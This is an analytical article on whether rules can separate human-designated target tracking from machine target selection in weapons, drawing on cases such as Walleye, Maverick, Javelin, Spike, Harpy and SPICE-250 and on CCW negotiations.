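# Human-designated target tracking and machine target selection: can a rule be drawn between them in software?

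## From seeing an object to striking it: who chooses the target

An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that can select and attack a target without further human action once someone has switched it on. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) trace the most commonly cited version of that definition to a US Department of Defense directive and note that other states have adopted similar ones. Many rules and proposals for such weapons allow a machine to follow a target that a person has chosen, but restrict machines that choose the target themselves.

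States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In November 2026, the treaty's review conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Any text that treats following a target differently from choosing one needs to define the difference in words that engineers and inspectors will interpret the same way.

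### One road, four vehicles

In a hypothetical case, a drone's camera points down at a country road as a tank drives along it, followed by two green lorries of the same make and then a bus. Somebody wants to destroy the first lorry.

- **Detecting** is finding that something is there: four vehicle-sized objects on the tarmac.
- **Identifying** is working out what each one is. The answer can be coarse (a vehicle), finer (a lorry) or very fine (the lorry that left a certain depot this morning).
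- **Selecting** is settling which particular object the weapon will attack, here the first lorry and not the second.
- **Tracking** is keeping hold of the first lorry as the picture changes, so that its position in each new frame really belongs to the same vehicle.
- **Engaging** is using force: firing, steering the weapon onto the lorry, setting off the warhead.

The military calls the whole chain the "detect-to-engage" sequence or "kill chain" (Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, divide it more finely, adding cueing (drawing an operator's attention to a possible target), prioritising, the timing of the shot and the detonation. They argue that calling a machine "autonomous" is meaningless without naming the task it performs alone.

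The order of the steps can change. Software might track all four vehicles for ten minutes before anyone decides to attack one, so tracking a vehicle does not show that anyone has selected it. Ranking targets can also amount to selecting one. A list that puts the tank first and the lorries second is only advice while a person reads it and decides what to attack, but it determines the target if the weapon has one warhead and attacks whatever is at the top.

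Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes a dispute among negotiators over whether to add "identify" to "select and engage" in the description of an autonomous weapon. The expert group's draft of December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, included all three verbs. If a person has confirmed that both green vehicles on the road are military lorries and the machine then chooses one to strike, a state might argue that the machine does not fit the description because it did not identify the target.

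### What the software does with the picture

A detector is software that finds objects of given classes in an image. Developers usually train it on many pictures in which people have outlined and named the objects. For each object it finds, the detector gives a class name, four numbers that define a rectangle around the object (the bounding box), and a confidence score, commonly between 0 and 1, for how well the contents of the box fit the class.

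Suppose the list reads: tank 0.93, lorry 0.88, lorry 0.85, bus 0.58 and, for a shadow at the roadside, lorry 0.34. Somebody has to set a cut-off. At 0.5, the operator sees boxes around the four real vehicles. At 0.3, the shadow also appears as a lorry, and at 0.6 the bus is missing from the screen. A score of 0.88 does not mean an 88 per cent chance that the object is a lorry unless the developers have checked the scores against known answers in similar pictures. Gubrud (2015), a critic of autonomous weapons, describes the same problem of setting a cut-off in an anti-ship missile that scores how well an unknown ship matches its database. Its makers can set the threshold high, but if they required certainty, the missile would never hit anything.

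Automatic target recognition (ATR), the older military counterpart, matches sensor data to stored target types without a person looking. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, date it to the 1970s. In the systems they studied, a signature either matches a template in the target library or does not. These systems often identify tanks by shape and height, and submarines by sound. Clutter and bad weather raise the rate of false detections. The library holds types, so ATR of this kind gives the same result for both green lorries, and something else must determine which one the weapon hits.

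That something is sometimes a person. Boulanin and Verbruggen counted 154 military systems with some automation in targeting:

- 50 used ATR as an aid to an operator who kept the decision to engage
- 49 could engage without an operator's direct involvement
- 31 gave operators such aid, but the survey could not establish whether they could also engage alone
- 24 were surveillance systems, all but one of them known to be unarmed.

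The count is nine years old and was not meant to be complete. Still, it includes the same kind of software both in systems that track a target a human has chosen and in systems that select targets themselves, which is the distinction the rules try to draw. For a fifth of the systems, researchers using open sources could not tell which kind they were.

A tracker, by contrast, takes an object in one frame and finds the same object in later frames. It starts from a seed, which is the first position, box or outline that marks what to follow. When an operator touches the first lorry on a screen, that touch is a designation (a person's act of marking an object, or a set of objects, as the target) and also supplies the seed. A box from a detector can supply a seed too. Many trackers have no stored description of a lorry and instead compare each new frame with what they have followed so far.

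Following a target can also require the software to identify it again, though. If the two lorries pass behind a line of trees and one comes out first, the software has to find the lost target and judge whether this lorry is the same object, a step called re-acquisition. If it picks the wrong lorry, the weapon hits a vehicle that nobody chose, even though the software was performing a function that every rule of this kind permits.

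### Five ways to divide the work

People and machines can divide the sequence in many ways. The table lists five, from the most human control over the choice of target to the least.

| Arrangement | On the road | Who settles which object the weapon hits |
|---|---|---|
| A person steers throughout | The operator flies the weapon into the first lorry by watching the camera picture | The person, up to the last moment |
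| A person marks an object and the machine follows | The operator touches the first lorry and the tracker holds it | The person, as long as the tracker stays on the same lorry |
| The machine proposes and a person confirms | The software puts a box round the first lorry and the operator presses "yes" | The person, but only from what the machine has put forward |
| A person marks a group or area and the machine picks within it | The operator outlines the convoy and the weapon takes one vehicle | The person settles the set, the machine settles the member |
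| The machine searches for a type | Someone sends the weapon to look for lorries anywhere along the road | The machine; people have settled only the description, the place and the time |

A system that proposes targets may need only a small change to attack them on its own. Gubrud calls a system "nearly autonomous" if it automates most of the targeting and firing but still needs a human to say "Go", and points out that someone could readily modify it to do without the signal. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) gives the example of the DroneHunter, an interceptor drone from the American company Fortem. The article places it "one small step removed" from the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon because many customers require a human operator, although the technology is capable of more autonomy.

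People disagree most about who has chosen the target when an operator marks a group. Work describes the CBU-105, an American air-dropped weapon that guides itself over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small submunitions, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to find and attack an armoured vehicle. The Pentagon counts such weapons as semi-autonomous because a person selected the group, although no person selected the individual vehicles. It matters a good deal whether the group is closed, meaning a list of particular objects, or open, meaning whatever meets a description. If a fifth vehicle joins a convoy of four, it is not a target if the operator marked those four vehicles, but it is if the operator marked "vehicles on this stretch". In September 2026 the chair of the expert group told delegates, according to the UN transcript, that a system still fits the description of an autonomous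 weapon when it determines for itself which objects to attack within a category or class.

A weapon can also move down the table during a single flight. The United States fielded the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile in the early 1980s and has since withdrawn it. The crew launched it on a bearing towards a particular enemy ship, with an estimate of the range. If the missile detected nothing at the end of its run, it began a radar search over the whole area that the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. The longer the flight, the larger that area became. Work classes the missile as an autonomous weapon, which seems right for the search, although the attack began with a person choosing one ship.

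### When the lock occurs and who chooses

The seeker is the sensor and processor in a weapon that find and follow the target. Passive seekers pick up heat, noise or radio signals from the target, while active seekers send out a signal, often radar, and detect its echo. A seeker "locks on" when it starts following one object and guiding the weapon toward it.

With lock-on before launch, the seeker is already tracking its target when the weapon is fired. With lock-on after launch, the seeker acquires its target in flight, either because a person selects it over a data link or because the seeker searches by itself. Designers have practical reasons for the later lock that are unrelated to letting a machine choose the target. Scharre and Horowitz give the most common one, which is that the target is often too far away for the seeker to detect at launch. The article *fire and forget* adds that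 an aircraft that must lock its missile before launch may have to expose itself to ground fire.

The timing of a lock does not show whether a person or a machine chose the target. In the road example, a missile in flight can send its camera picture back to an operator, who marks the first of the two lorries when the missile is halfway there. The missile then locks after launch on a target that a person chose. If the missile instead carries the template of a lorry and takes the first match it finds, it locks at the same point in the flight, but no person has chosen between the two. A lock before firing does not prove that a person chose the target either. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun that can reportedly detect and lock on to a human-sized target 3 km away in daylight. Its makers designed it to carry out every step without an operator, so before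 firing it could lock on to someone whom no person had picked.

A third kind of late lock is harder to classify. In Scharre and Horowitz's air-to-air example, the pilot sees a radar contact, decides to attack that aircraft and fires. A missile that locks on after launch receives no data on the particular aircraft. It flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker and searches for anything that fits its parameters. The pilot times and aims the shot so that only the intended aircraft will be inside the acquisition basket, the area the seeker can search when it switches on. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that the pilot has chosen the target. If a second aircraft strays into the basket, however, the seeker's logic determines which one the missile attacks, yet the missile itself is the same in both cases. They accept in a footnote that one therefore has to examine the doctrine and procedures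 for a weapon's use as well as its technical specifications.

Gubrud rejects their conclusion. He considers a system autonomous if it operates without further human intervention, and says that hitting what its operator intended only means it has not malfunctioned yet. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* gives an example that supports him: a missile that homes in on a radar after launch will do so even if the radar is on the roof of a school, because nobody is supervising it any longer. But the pilot did choose the radar. The pilot's mistake was about the site, and a rule about who selects the target would not have caught it.

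Gubrud's test is easier to apply, since an observer can see whether an operator does anything after launch. But it also covers a large share of the homing missiles that armed forces already own, as he admits, and he proposes listing exceptions for some of them. Scharre and Horowitz's test excludes those missiles, but it depends on what a person intended and on how empty the sky or the road was.

This dispute raises two questions. The first is what "human selects, machine tracks" means. Gubrud asks whether selection means a commander's decision, an operator's command to the weapon or a "Go" in reply to a machine's proposal, and whether a person may specify a target by name, type, location or behaviour. Each answer puts the line in a different place in the table. The second is whether an inspector could find anything in hardware, code or test behaviour that corresponds to the line. Hepworth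 and colleagues report that there is no universally accepted standard or benchmark for deciding objectively whether a device is a fully autonomous weapon.

DODAAM added safeguards to its sentry gun after prospective buyers worried about mistakes, and offered three modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password and give the command to shoot. In the second, an operator watches and can override the gun, and in the third, the gun works without supervision. In the years before the 2017 survey, DODAAM said that all its customers used the first mode. Because the modes are settings on one product, an inspector who examined only the gun's exterior could not tell which mode its owners had chosen or how quickly they could switch to another.

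## Missiles locked onto a target before launch: Walleye, Maverick and Javelin

The choice of target is easiest to observe when a person has to make it before launch. Three American weapons work this way: the Walleye glide bomb of 1967, the Maverick air-to-ground missile of the early 1970s and the Javelin anti-tank missile, in service since 1996. In each case someone finds the target, points the seeker at it, checks that the seeker has locked on and fires. After that nobody needs to steer because the tracker keeps the weapon on the target, although test records include several cases in which it failed to do so.

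### Walleye and the contrast edge

Walleye was an unpowered bomb with large fins and a television camera in its nose that sent a picture to a screen in the cockpit. A first-hand account in Flight Journal describes how the two-man crew of an F-4D fighter used it. The pilot manoeuvred until the dot in his gunsight lay on the chosen point and called "on target". The officer behind him checked the same point on his own television, squeezed a trigger to start the tracker and called "lock-on". The pilot verified the target on his screen, then released the bomb 8 to 10 miles away. These steps took less than five seconds, and the aircraft could turn away at once.

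After locking on, the Walleye's guidance system compared the current image with the image at the moment of lock and corrected the bomb's course, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Martin Marietta AGM-62 Walleye I*.

A contrast tracker can make that comparison with very little memory. Suppose the picture shows a white wall against dark trees, so that the brightness jumps where the wall ends. The electronics measure brightness only inside a small window, the tracking gate, which the crew has placed over that jump. If the jump is further left in the next frame, the gate moves left until the jump is central again. The gate's distance from the middle of the camera's view shows how far the bomb is off course, and the fins correct for it. The tracker follows a difference in brightness at a place that a person picked, and nothing in this loop represents the type of object there,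 such as a power station or a bridge.

The method works only if the target's edge stays sharp. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) dates the first demonstration of Walleye's automatic homing to January 1963, when a bomb hit its target directly at a Navy test station in California. On 19 May 1967 a Navy pilot hit Hanoi's main power plant with a Walleye. HistoryNet calls this the bomb's first use in combat, though other accounts report several earlier drops. The Air Force began its own combat tests that August. It had excellent results in good visibility against lightly defended, high-contrast targets, but less success later in harder conditions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the weather and the nature of the targets in Vietnam often caused the tracker to fail.

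The F-4D crew also found that Walleye worked best when shadows were short, probably because the border of a shadow is also a brightness edge, and a contrast tracker cannot distinguish a wall from the shadow beside it. If haze or smoke hid the edge, the gate could settle on another edge nearby or on nothing useful. The bomb had no stored description of the target that it could use to find it again.

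### Maverick and the drifting gate

Maverick put a tracker of the same kind into a missile with a rocket motor. Early versions used television, and later ones used an imaging infrared seeker, which builds its picture from differences in temperature. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Many Battles of Maverick* explains that television failed in darkness and poor contrast, while the infrared seeker could pick up a vehicle that had stood idle for hours, or even a building. The infrared tracker could lock onto objects hotter or colder than their surroundings.

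The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, described the pilot's tasks in its review of the infrared version (GAO (1983)). The pilot flew to an agreed point, found the target area, transferred the target to the missile's video display, picked it out there, locked on and launched. Other equipment could help with the early steps. Some aircraft had a sensor that detected the spot of a laser someone else was shining on the target. On the F-4G, a receiver that located radar transmitters could point the missile's seeker towards them. There, a machine indicated where to look and a pilot confirmed, with the same missile that other pilots aimed by eye.

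People also had to tell friend from foe. The Air Force relied on the laser spot and on instructions from controllers on the ground or in the air. One study quoted by GAO suggests that a library of heat signatures would have been a poor substitute at the time, because a tank's signature varied more with the weather and how its crew had been running it than signatures differed between types of vehicle.

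Pilots sometimes chose the wrong target, and the testers counted this against them. In one scenario, F-111 crews attacked a mock fuel depot with two empty earth enclosures, a third holding a large fuel bladder, and 192 drums. Only the bladder and the drums counted as valid targets. The crews knew the exact locations beforehand, yet this scenario was among the four mission types with the lowest rates of locking onto a valid target. The public version of GAO's review omits these rates, along with most of its other figures.

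Testers call it a breaklock when the seeker loses its target. In an earlier test in Europe, the term meant that the tracking gate had drifted off the target without any action by the pilot. In the 1981 and 1982 trials, the Air Force did not count a breaklock against the missile if the pilot caused it, or if a hill blocked the view after a real missile would already have hit. GAO therefore warned against comparing the breaklock rates of the two tests. Most of the evidence came from flights in which the missile stayed on the aircraft while its seeker tracked. These flights show how well a lock holds, but the aircraft does not follow the path a missile would fly to impact.

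Critics said that in early Air Force tests, rocks heated by the midday sun had easily drawn the Maverick off its target. Hughes, the manufacturer, called the criticism out of date and claimed 20 direct hits in 26 launches by October 1982, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Maverick Makes Perfect Score*. GAO also counted 26 live launches up to that August, but its public text omits the number of hits. Hughes later announced the results of 11 more tests, but they came from a larger series whose overall success rate was classified. The manufacturer's figures therefore don't show whether hot rocks were still a problem.

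Schafer Corporation's *USAF Weapon System Evaluation Program* (1999) provides better evidence. Schafer, a contractor, analysed test firings for the Air Force using missiles that sent back their flight data and the seeker's picture. At a Florida air base in February 1998, pilots fired eleven television-guided Mavericks at tanks from less than two miles away, and all eleven hit. They also fired six infrared Mavericks, the AGM-65G model. Three hit simulated buildings. The other three, fired at small targets, flew over them and struck the ground beyond.

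One of these three flights lasted 7.3 seconds. The missile tracked a tank steadily almost to the end by following its centre, which the software recalculated for every frame. As the missile closed in, the tank grew in the picture faster than the gate around it, until the tank no longer fit inside the gate and the software was calculating the centre of only part of it. About 0.17 seconds before the missile passed over the tank, the gate shifted away from the tank's true centre, and the missile, still in stable flight, continued steering towards the wrong point.

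Schafer then looked back over 90 launches of this model against small targets since 1993:

- 50 hit
- 14 flew over the target
- 26 missed in some other way.

An older infrared model, the AGM-65D, hit in about 71 per cent of 65 launches over the same period, compared with 56 per cent for the G. If the overflights had been hits, the two models' hit rates would have been almost the same. The gate is therefore a convincing explanation for the difference, though Schafer wanted further study of the exact cause. The manufacturer changed the software, and the Air Force planned test flights of the new version for 1999.

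One of the three missiles that overflew in February 1998 had locked onto a fire on the ground with a heat signature similar to a tank's, and it tracked the fire steadily until the final moments. Schafer lists this as a launch against an invalid target but does not say whether the pilot mistook the fire for a tank or the seeker settled on the fire when the pilot commanded a lock.

### Javelin and the growing picture

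Javelin is a shoulder-carried weapon made up of a missile in a disposable tube and a reusable launch unit with day and night sights. GAO's *Javelin Antitank Weapon* (1992) describes how the gunner finds a possible target in the infrared sight and tries to identify it. The gunner then chooses a flat path to hit a target under cover, or a high path to hit the thinner armour on top of a tank. Javelin's gunner can take cover or fire again as soon as the missile has gone, whereas the gunner of the older Dragon had to guide its missile all the way to the target.

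In principle, a seeker like this can track a patch of the image instead of a single edge. At lock-on, the tracker stores the small rectangle of infrared image that the gunner has marked. In each new frame, it compares this patch with the image at several nearby positions, scores how closely the warm and cool areas match, and takes the best match as the target's new position. A patch carries more information than an edge because it includes a hot engine, a cooler turret and some of the ground around them.

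Tracking is difficult because the picture changes as the missile approaches. A tank first seen from 2,000 metres looks twice as wide at 1,000 metres and ten times as wide at 200. A patch stored at launch would soon match only a corner of the tank. On the high path, the view also changes from the side of the tank to its roof. The tracker therefore has to update the patch by replacing it with the image it has just found, or blending the two, while allowing for the larger size.

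Refreshing the patch can make the tracker drift off its target. If one match is slightly off, the new patch includes a strip of ground, and the tracker then searches for the tank and ground together. Small errors can add up until the patch contains mostly background, or a warmer vehicle alongside, even though each frame closely matched the one before. Refreshing less often slows the drift but leaves the tracker searching for an outdated view of the tank. Trackers trained on large collections of video have reduced this problem but not eliminated it. The gunner can't guide Javelin after launch, so if it loses its target in flight, the obvious remedy is to fire a second missile.

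The Army and Marine Corps required Javelin to be capable of "recognizing" categories of target, such as trucks as opposed to tanks. In GAO's account, the gunner looks at the image and attempts the identification, so the requirement concerned how much the sight let a person make out, not automatic target recognition. It did not extend to telling friend from foe, or one type of tank from another. GAO pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, in which, according to the Pentagon, friendly fire caused all nine permanent losses of American M1A1 tanks. It recommended that the Pentagon decide whether Javelin should let gunners tell friend from foe and distinguish types of tank. GAO's *Army Acquisition* (1994) covered, among other subjects, a plan to improve identification through training.

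Later upgrades have mostly given the gunner a better picture or improved other parts of the missile. A 2012 Army handbook, hosted by FAS, says an improved launch unit has a longer range for identifying targets. According to Janes (2022), the E-model missile received digital control electronics and the F-model a warhead that is more effective against light vehicles and people. The latest launch unit has new daylight and infrared cameras in a smaller case. Shephard Media's *Improved British Army Javelin launcher passes milestone as more missile orders placed* reports the manufacturer's claim that this unit doubles "target detection and recognition". Defence Blog's *US Army tests lightweight Javelin upgrade* cites an official test report from March 2024, which found that soldiers engaged targets at least as well with it as with the old unit.

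The next missile, the G-model, changes the seeker. *Javelin ATGM goes light* (Hughes, 2015) reported plans for an uncooled infrared sensor with improved "detection, recognition and identification" and faster engagement. The manufacturers expected it in service by the end of that decade, but a missile failed in a flight test in the 2022 fiscal year. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, was still reporting analysis of that failure in its review for 2025, *Javelin Antitank Missile System*, and expected four more years of development and testing.

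That review lists a new seeker, guidance electronics, battery unit and launch tube for the missile, and new cameras for the launch unit. It mentions no software that finds or names targets for the gunner. This is reasonable evidence that neither upgrade had a recognition aid as a declared feature, but not proof, because part of the 2024 test report is classified. In a sales brochure, "recognition" can describe either a sharper picture for a person or a program that labels what is in the picture, so an inspector would have to ask which is meant. DOT&E also records two software updates to the launch unit that soldiers had not yet tried in integrated tests, so what the unit does can change after it has passed a test.

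### When the lock slides to something else

With all three weapons, the moment of choice is easy to identify because a person has to point the seeker at something and command the lock. Walleye and Maverick cannot search for a target themselves. Their trackers also hold no list of what counts as a target. The 1998 ground fire is good evidence of this, since a missile that had to match a stored description of a tank would have had some chance of rejecting a fire. Maverick has locked onto tanks, buildings and fuel drums because pilots pointed it at them.

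The Navy's fact file *AGM-65 Maverick Guided Missile* (2021) describes the infrared targeting of one version, the AGM-65F, as optimised for tracking ships. This may make a ship easier to follow, but it does not by itself enable the missile to find one. Pentagon policy counts fire-and-forget weapons as semi-autonomous if they follow a target a person has chosen, and that description seems right for these missiles at the moment of launch.

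The claim that a person chose the target is weaker a few seconds later, because the tracker can slide from a tank to a hot rock. It has then in effect selected the rock, which nobody chose. This is arguably a malfunction, since the software isn't written to target rocks and the gate can slide only to something close to the tank in the image. A weapon that searches for targets, by contrast, works from a description and can attack an object that nobody has marked.

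The reply is convincing about design. Maverick's gate sometimes drifts, but that doesn't put it in the same class as a missile that searches for ships. The difference matters little, though, to people in a lorry parked beside the tank. A rule that a human must select the target doesn't ensure that these weapons hit that target, because the pilot or gunner controls only the designation at launch. Whether the weapon hits the designated object depends on how well the tracker holds it, so a rule would have to set a separate limit on the tracker's error rate.

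The 1998 overflights were a different kind of failure, in which the missiles steered towards a wrongly calculated point and hit the ground there instead of switching to another object. It would therefore also be wrong to count every loss of track as a machine's choice of target. It is harder to establish how often a lock moved to another object. Schafer traced the overflights in detail, but its tally of launches since 1993 gives no causes for the 26 other misses, and the claim about sun-heated rocks rests on what critics said about tests whose results remained largely secret.

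A rule might also require a weapon to break off its attack when it loses the target, but that works only if the weapon detects the loss. In the flight that Schafer Corporation examined most closely, the missile raised no break-lock flag while it steered towards the wrong point. The software specifications would not have revealed the fault either, because they gave identical equations for how fast the gate should grow in the older and newer infrared models. When engineers showed both seekers the same target in a laboratory, the newer model's gate grew about a third as fast as the older one's.

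## Missiles that find their target after launch: Spike, Harpy and SPICE-250

Some weapons are launched before their seekers lock onto a target. Three Israeli examples differ in how the target is then chosen. With the longer-range versions of the Spike missile, an operator watches the seeker's image and can mark a target during the flight. Harpy circles over an area and dives on a radar whose signal matches an entry in its memory. SPICE-250, a glide bomb, compares its camera image with types of target that its software learned beforehand.

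The law of war allows a finer division of the work than asking who "selected" the target. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires people who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides that duty into four parts:

- gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings
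- assessing how reliable that information is
- legal characterization, which means deciding whether the target counts as a military objective
- individuation, which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the other steps were about.

Of the four parts, the treaty spells out only the legal characterization. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, infers the other three from the treaty's wording, its drafting history and military manuals. His argument depends mostly on individuation. Even if every mobile rocket launcher is a military objective, an attacker still has to find out whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. People who have already picked out the object can finish all four parts before launch. But if the weapon has to find the object, Sari argues, individuation can happen only in flight, and the weapon does it.

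### Spike and the picture from the seeker

Spike comes from Rafael, an Israeli arms manufacturer. The basic version works much like Javelin and locks onto its target before launch. Longer-range versions add a fibre-optic cable or a radio link between the missile and the operator. The largest, Spike NLOS ("non line of sight"), can navigate to an area set in advance. The operator then uses the missile's camera to identify a target there and lock on, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*.

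*Spike LR2*, a product page from the missile's European supplier, EuroSpike, lists four modes for the missile, which has a range of 5.5 km when launched from the ground. In "fire and forget", the missile follows its target without further help. In "fire and observe/update", the gunner can correct the aim, switch targets or call off the attack over the fibre-optic link. The other two are a manual mode and "fire to coordinate". An older EuroSpike page on another version, the ER2, describes "fire and steer", in which the operator launches without a lock and steers the missile by hand. EuroSpike lists no mode in which either missile searches for a type of target by itself.

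People therefore choose the launch direction or the area beforehand, and during the flight a person can still choose which object to hit. The missile only works out where that object is in each new frame. The operator may have little time to choose, however. EuroSpike gives the LR2's speed as 130 to 180 metres per second, so a flight over the full 5.5 km lasts about 31 to 42 seconds, and the target may come into view only partway through.

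This arrangement also depends on the link. EuroSpike's *Spike NLOS* says the radio frequencies are immune to jamming, but that is a sales claim. EuroSpike doesn't describe what the missile is programmed to do if jamming cuts the link before the operator has marked anything. Nor does it explain whether a missile fired at coordinates simply hits that point or looks for an object near it. If it simply hits the point, a person has designated a piece of ground, and no machine chooses a different lorry if the intended one has driven away and the missile hits the road.

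A newer function makes the division less clear. Mönch's *Enhanced Capabilities Include Salvo Control* (2022) reports that the sixth generation of Spike NLOS can receive an aerial picture of a target, match it with its own video in flight, and so designate the target to an operator. Rafael's example in Joint Forces News goes beyond this, with the missile distinguishing the commander's tank from several others nearby and striking it directly.

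A person can designate a particular tank by supplying a photograph of it, much as they could by touching it on a screen. But most of what the photograph shows is shared by every tank of the same model. If the photographed tank has moved off and another of that model has taken its place, the software may have very little to distinguish them. An operator who receives the match as a suggestion can correct it, but may be busy, since one person can control up to four of these missiles at once.

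### Harpy and the radar library

In its brochure *HARPY* (2025), Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) calls Harpy "fully autonomous and independent" and claims that it searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars. IAI adds on its product page that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. So nobody needs to have chosen a particular radar before launch.

Harpy's seeker is a radio receiver that homes in on the source of a radar signal. Receivers of this kind can generally also measure the signal's frequency, the length of its pulses and the interval between them, which tend to differ between types of radar. To identify the type, software checks whether these measurements are close enough to the values stored in a library. Wide tolerances let the weapon recognise a radar whose crew has changed its settings, but they also cause more false matches. As in other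 automatic target recognition (ATR) systems, the library describes types of target, so it doesn't specify which particular radar to attack.

In Sari's account, people set the patrol area, the library and the certainty required for a match. The weapon then determines which signals match and which radar to attack, and it aborts automatically if the radar stops transmitting before impact. He attributes the library and the abort to the manufacturer, but his quotations about them come from Automated Decision Research, a group that monitors autonomous weapons. IAI mentions neither in its October 2025 brochure or on its product page. A weapon that identifies enemy radars must have some stored description of them, so the library is a fairly safe inference, but the evidence for the abort is weaker.

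If the abort works as reported, Harpy breaks off because it has lost the signal it was steering by. Going silent doesn't change the target's legal status, since it is still a military radar. The abort may save a crew that switches off in time, but it doesn't protect people living next to a radar that keeps transmitting.

Sari considers Harpy's share of verification modest because it confirms its target by the feature that defines the whole class, a hostile emission, and strikes at once, so it doesn't have to track the target over time. But a pulse pattern can't establish that a radar is hostile, because it can indicate the model but not the owner, and both sides in a war may use the same model. The planners therefore have to choose an area that keeps friendly and neutral radars out of reach. The strike isn't quite immediate either, because Harpy's automatic abort is useful only if a radar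 can go silent during the dive.

The longer the weapon stays in the area, the harder it is to keep other radars out. A 2021 Brookings article that Sari quotes gives Harpy's search time as 2.5 hours, and Palladyne AI's vendor page, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, advertises missions of up to nine hours. A friendly unit could set up a radar in the area during that time. Crews can also send several Harpies to cover one target area without overlapping, according to Military Periscope's *Harpy lethal UAV*. People then assign each Harpy part of the area but still don't choose which radar it attacks. This differs greatly from the case US policy allows for, in which a pilot fires at one aircraft and relies on the acquisition basket being nearly empty.

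### SPICE-250 and the learned target type

SPICE-250 is a 113 kg bomb with folding wings that can glide up to 100 km. Hughes's *Rafael enhances SPICE 250 with advanced automatic target recognition capability* describes the bomb's older way of finding a target, which is scene matching. On its approach, the bomb compares the live picture with reference data about the target area stored in its memory. The method is meant for fixed targets such as buildings. The bomb locks on late in the flight, but a person chose the target when planning the mission.

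In June 2019, Rafael announced a second method, automatic target recognition, which is mainly useful against moving vehicles. *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250* (Valpolini, 2019) reproduces the press release. On the way to the release point, the pilot selects a type of target and assigns a target to each bomb. (Britain's Brimstone missiles, by contrast, can divide a group of targets among themselves.) The bombs glide to the area, where the recognition software finds the targets. Each bomb then homes in on its "pre-defined target", either by itself or with a person in the loop.

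Rafael's release doesn't make clear what "allocates a target" would mean on the road with the two green lorries. The pilot may have marked the first lorry in a picture, leaving the bomb to find that vehicle again. Or the pilot may have chosen "lorry" and a position, and the bomb attacks whichever lorry it recognises near there. Recognition by type doesn't distinguish the two lorries, so the bomb's own logic determines which one it hits unless the allocation includes something more specific, such as a picture or a continuously updated position.

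C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019) reports that three-dimensional models of the targets are uploaded, and the software separates a convoy of interest from vehicles it has learned to ignore. Gideon Weiss, a marketing executive at Rafael, said recognition becomes more robust as the data better represent the real target.

One legal difficulty, according to Sari, is that the software recognises shapes and other visible features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, whereas Harpy detects the radar signal itself. A lorry may be a military objective because an army is using it to carry ammunition, but a civilian haulier may own the same model. How well the bomb distinguishes the two lorries depends on how closely their visible features correspond to military use.

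C4ISRNET also asked whether the bomb would select a secondary target if it couldn't find the one a person had chosen. Weiss replied that this was a matter for users' policies and rules of engagement, including how they set the recognition probabilities. But according to the article, automatic selection of a secondary target might be added in an upgrade if enough customers wanted it. So in 2019 Weiss was leaving users to set policy for a function that Rafael had apparently not yet built. If Rafael did add it, the bomb that finds an allocated target would also be able to choose a substitute, and a user's setting might determine when it did so.

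An update could also change what the bomb recognises. The rack under the aircraft's wing records pictures from each bomb up to impact, and Weiss described using such recordings to update the recognition software. After an update, a bomb might attack a certain vehicle that it would have passed over a month earlier, with no visible change to the hardware. Rafael's release places the learning before the strike, so nothing suggests that the recognition software changes in flight.

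Almost all of this is the company's own claim. Weiss said that flight tests had proved the software robust, but neither the release nor C4ISRNET gives the number of flights or the rate of false recognitions. The Air Force's contractor published much more about Maverick. Rafael described SPICE as "combat-proven" in the same release, but this refers to a family of bombs in service since 2003. About a year later, FlightGlobal's *Rafael’s latest Spice missile identifies its target using artificial intelligence* reported that the SPICE-250 was not yet operational. Egozi's more recent *AI-Enhanced SPICE 250 ER Extends Rafael’s Precision Strike Reach* calls the SPICE-250 itself combat-proven, but that doesn't establish that anyone has used the recognition mode in combat.

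### Who verifies what, and when

Sari applies his four parts to Harpy and SPICE-250, and they can also be applied to Spike. The table assumes that the Spike operator marks the target in flight and that SPICE-250 uses target recognition without a person in the loop.

| | Spike | Harpy | SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people fix before launch | Launch direction or area, often an intended target | Patrol area, radar library, match threshold | Target type and allocation, target models, match threshold |
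| Gathering information | The camera supplies a live picture to the operator | People supply the library, the seeker picks up signals | People supply the models, the camera supplies the view |
| Assessing reliability | The operator judges the picture | The weapon applies the threshold | The weapon applies the threshold |
| Legal characterization | People, who can reconsider it while looking at the object | People, in advance, for types of radar | People, in advance, for types of object |
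| Individuation | The operator marks the object and the tracker holds it | The weapon | The pilot in part, through the allocation, and the weapon for the rest |

The last entry for SPICE-250 differs from Sari's account, which assigns individuation entirely to the weapon. His conclusion rests on an ideal type modelled on SPICE-250. He assumes that this bomb searches an area for several kinds of target, such as air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and divides its attack among them. That goes well beyond what Rafael announced in 2019, when a pilot still allocated a target to each bomb.

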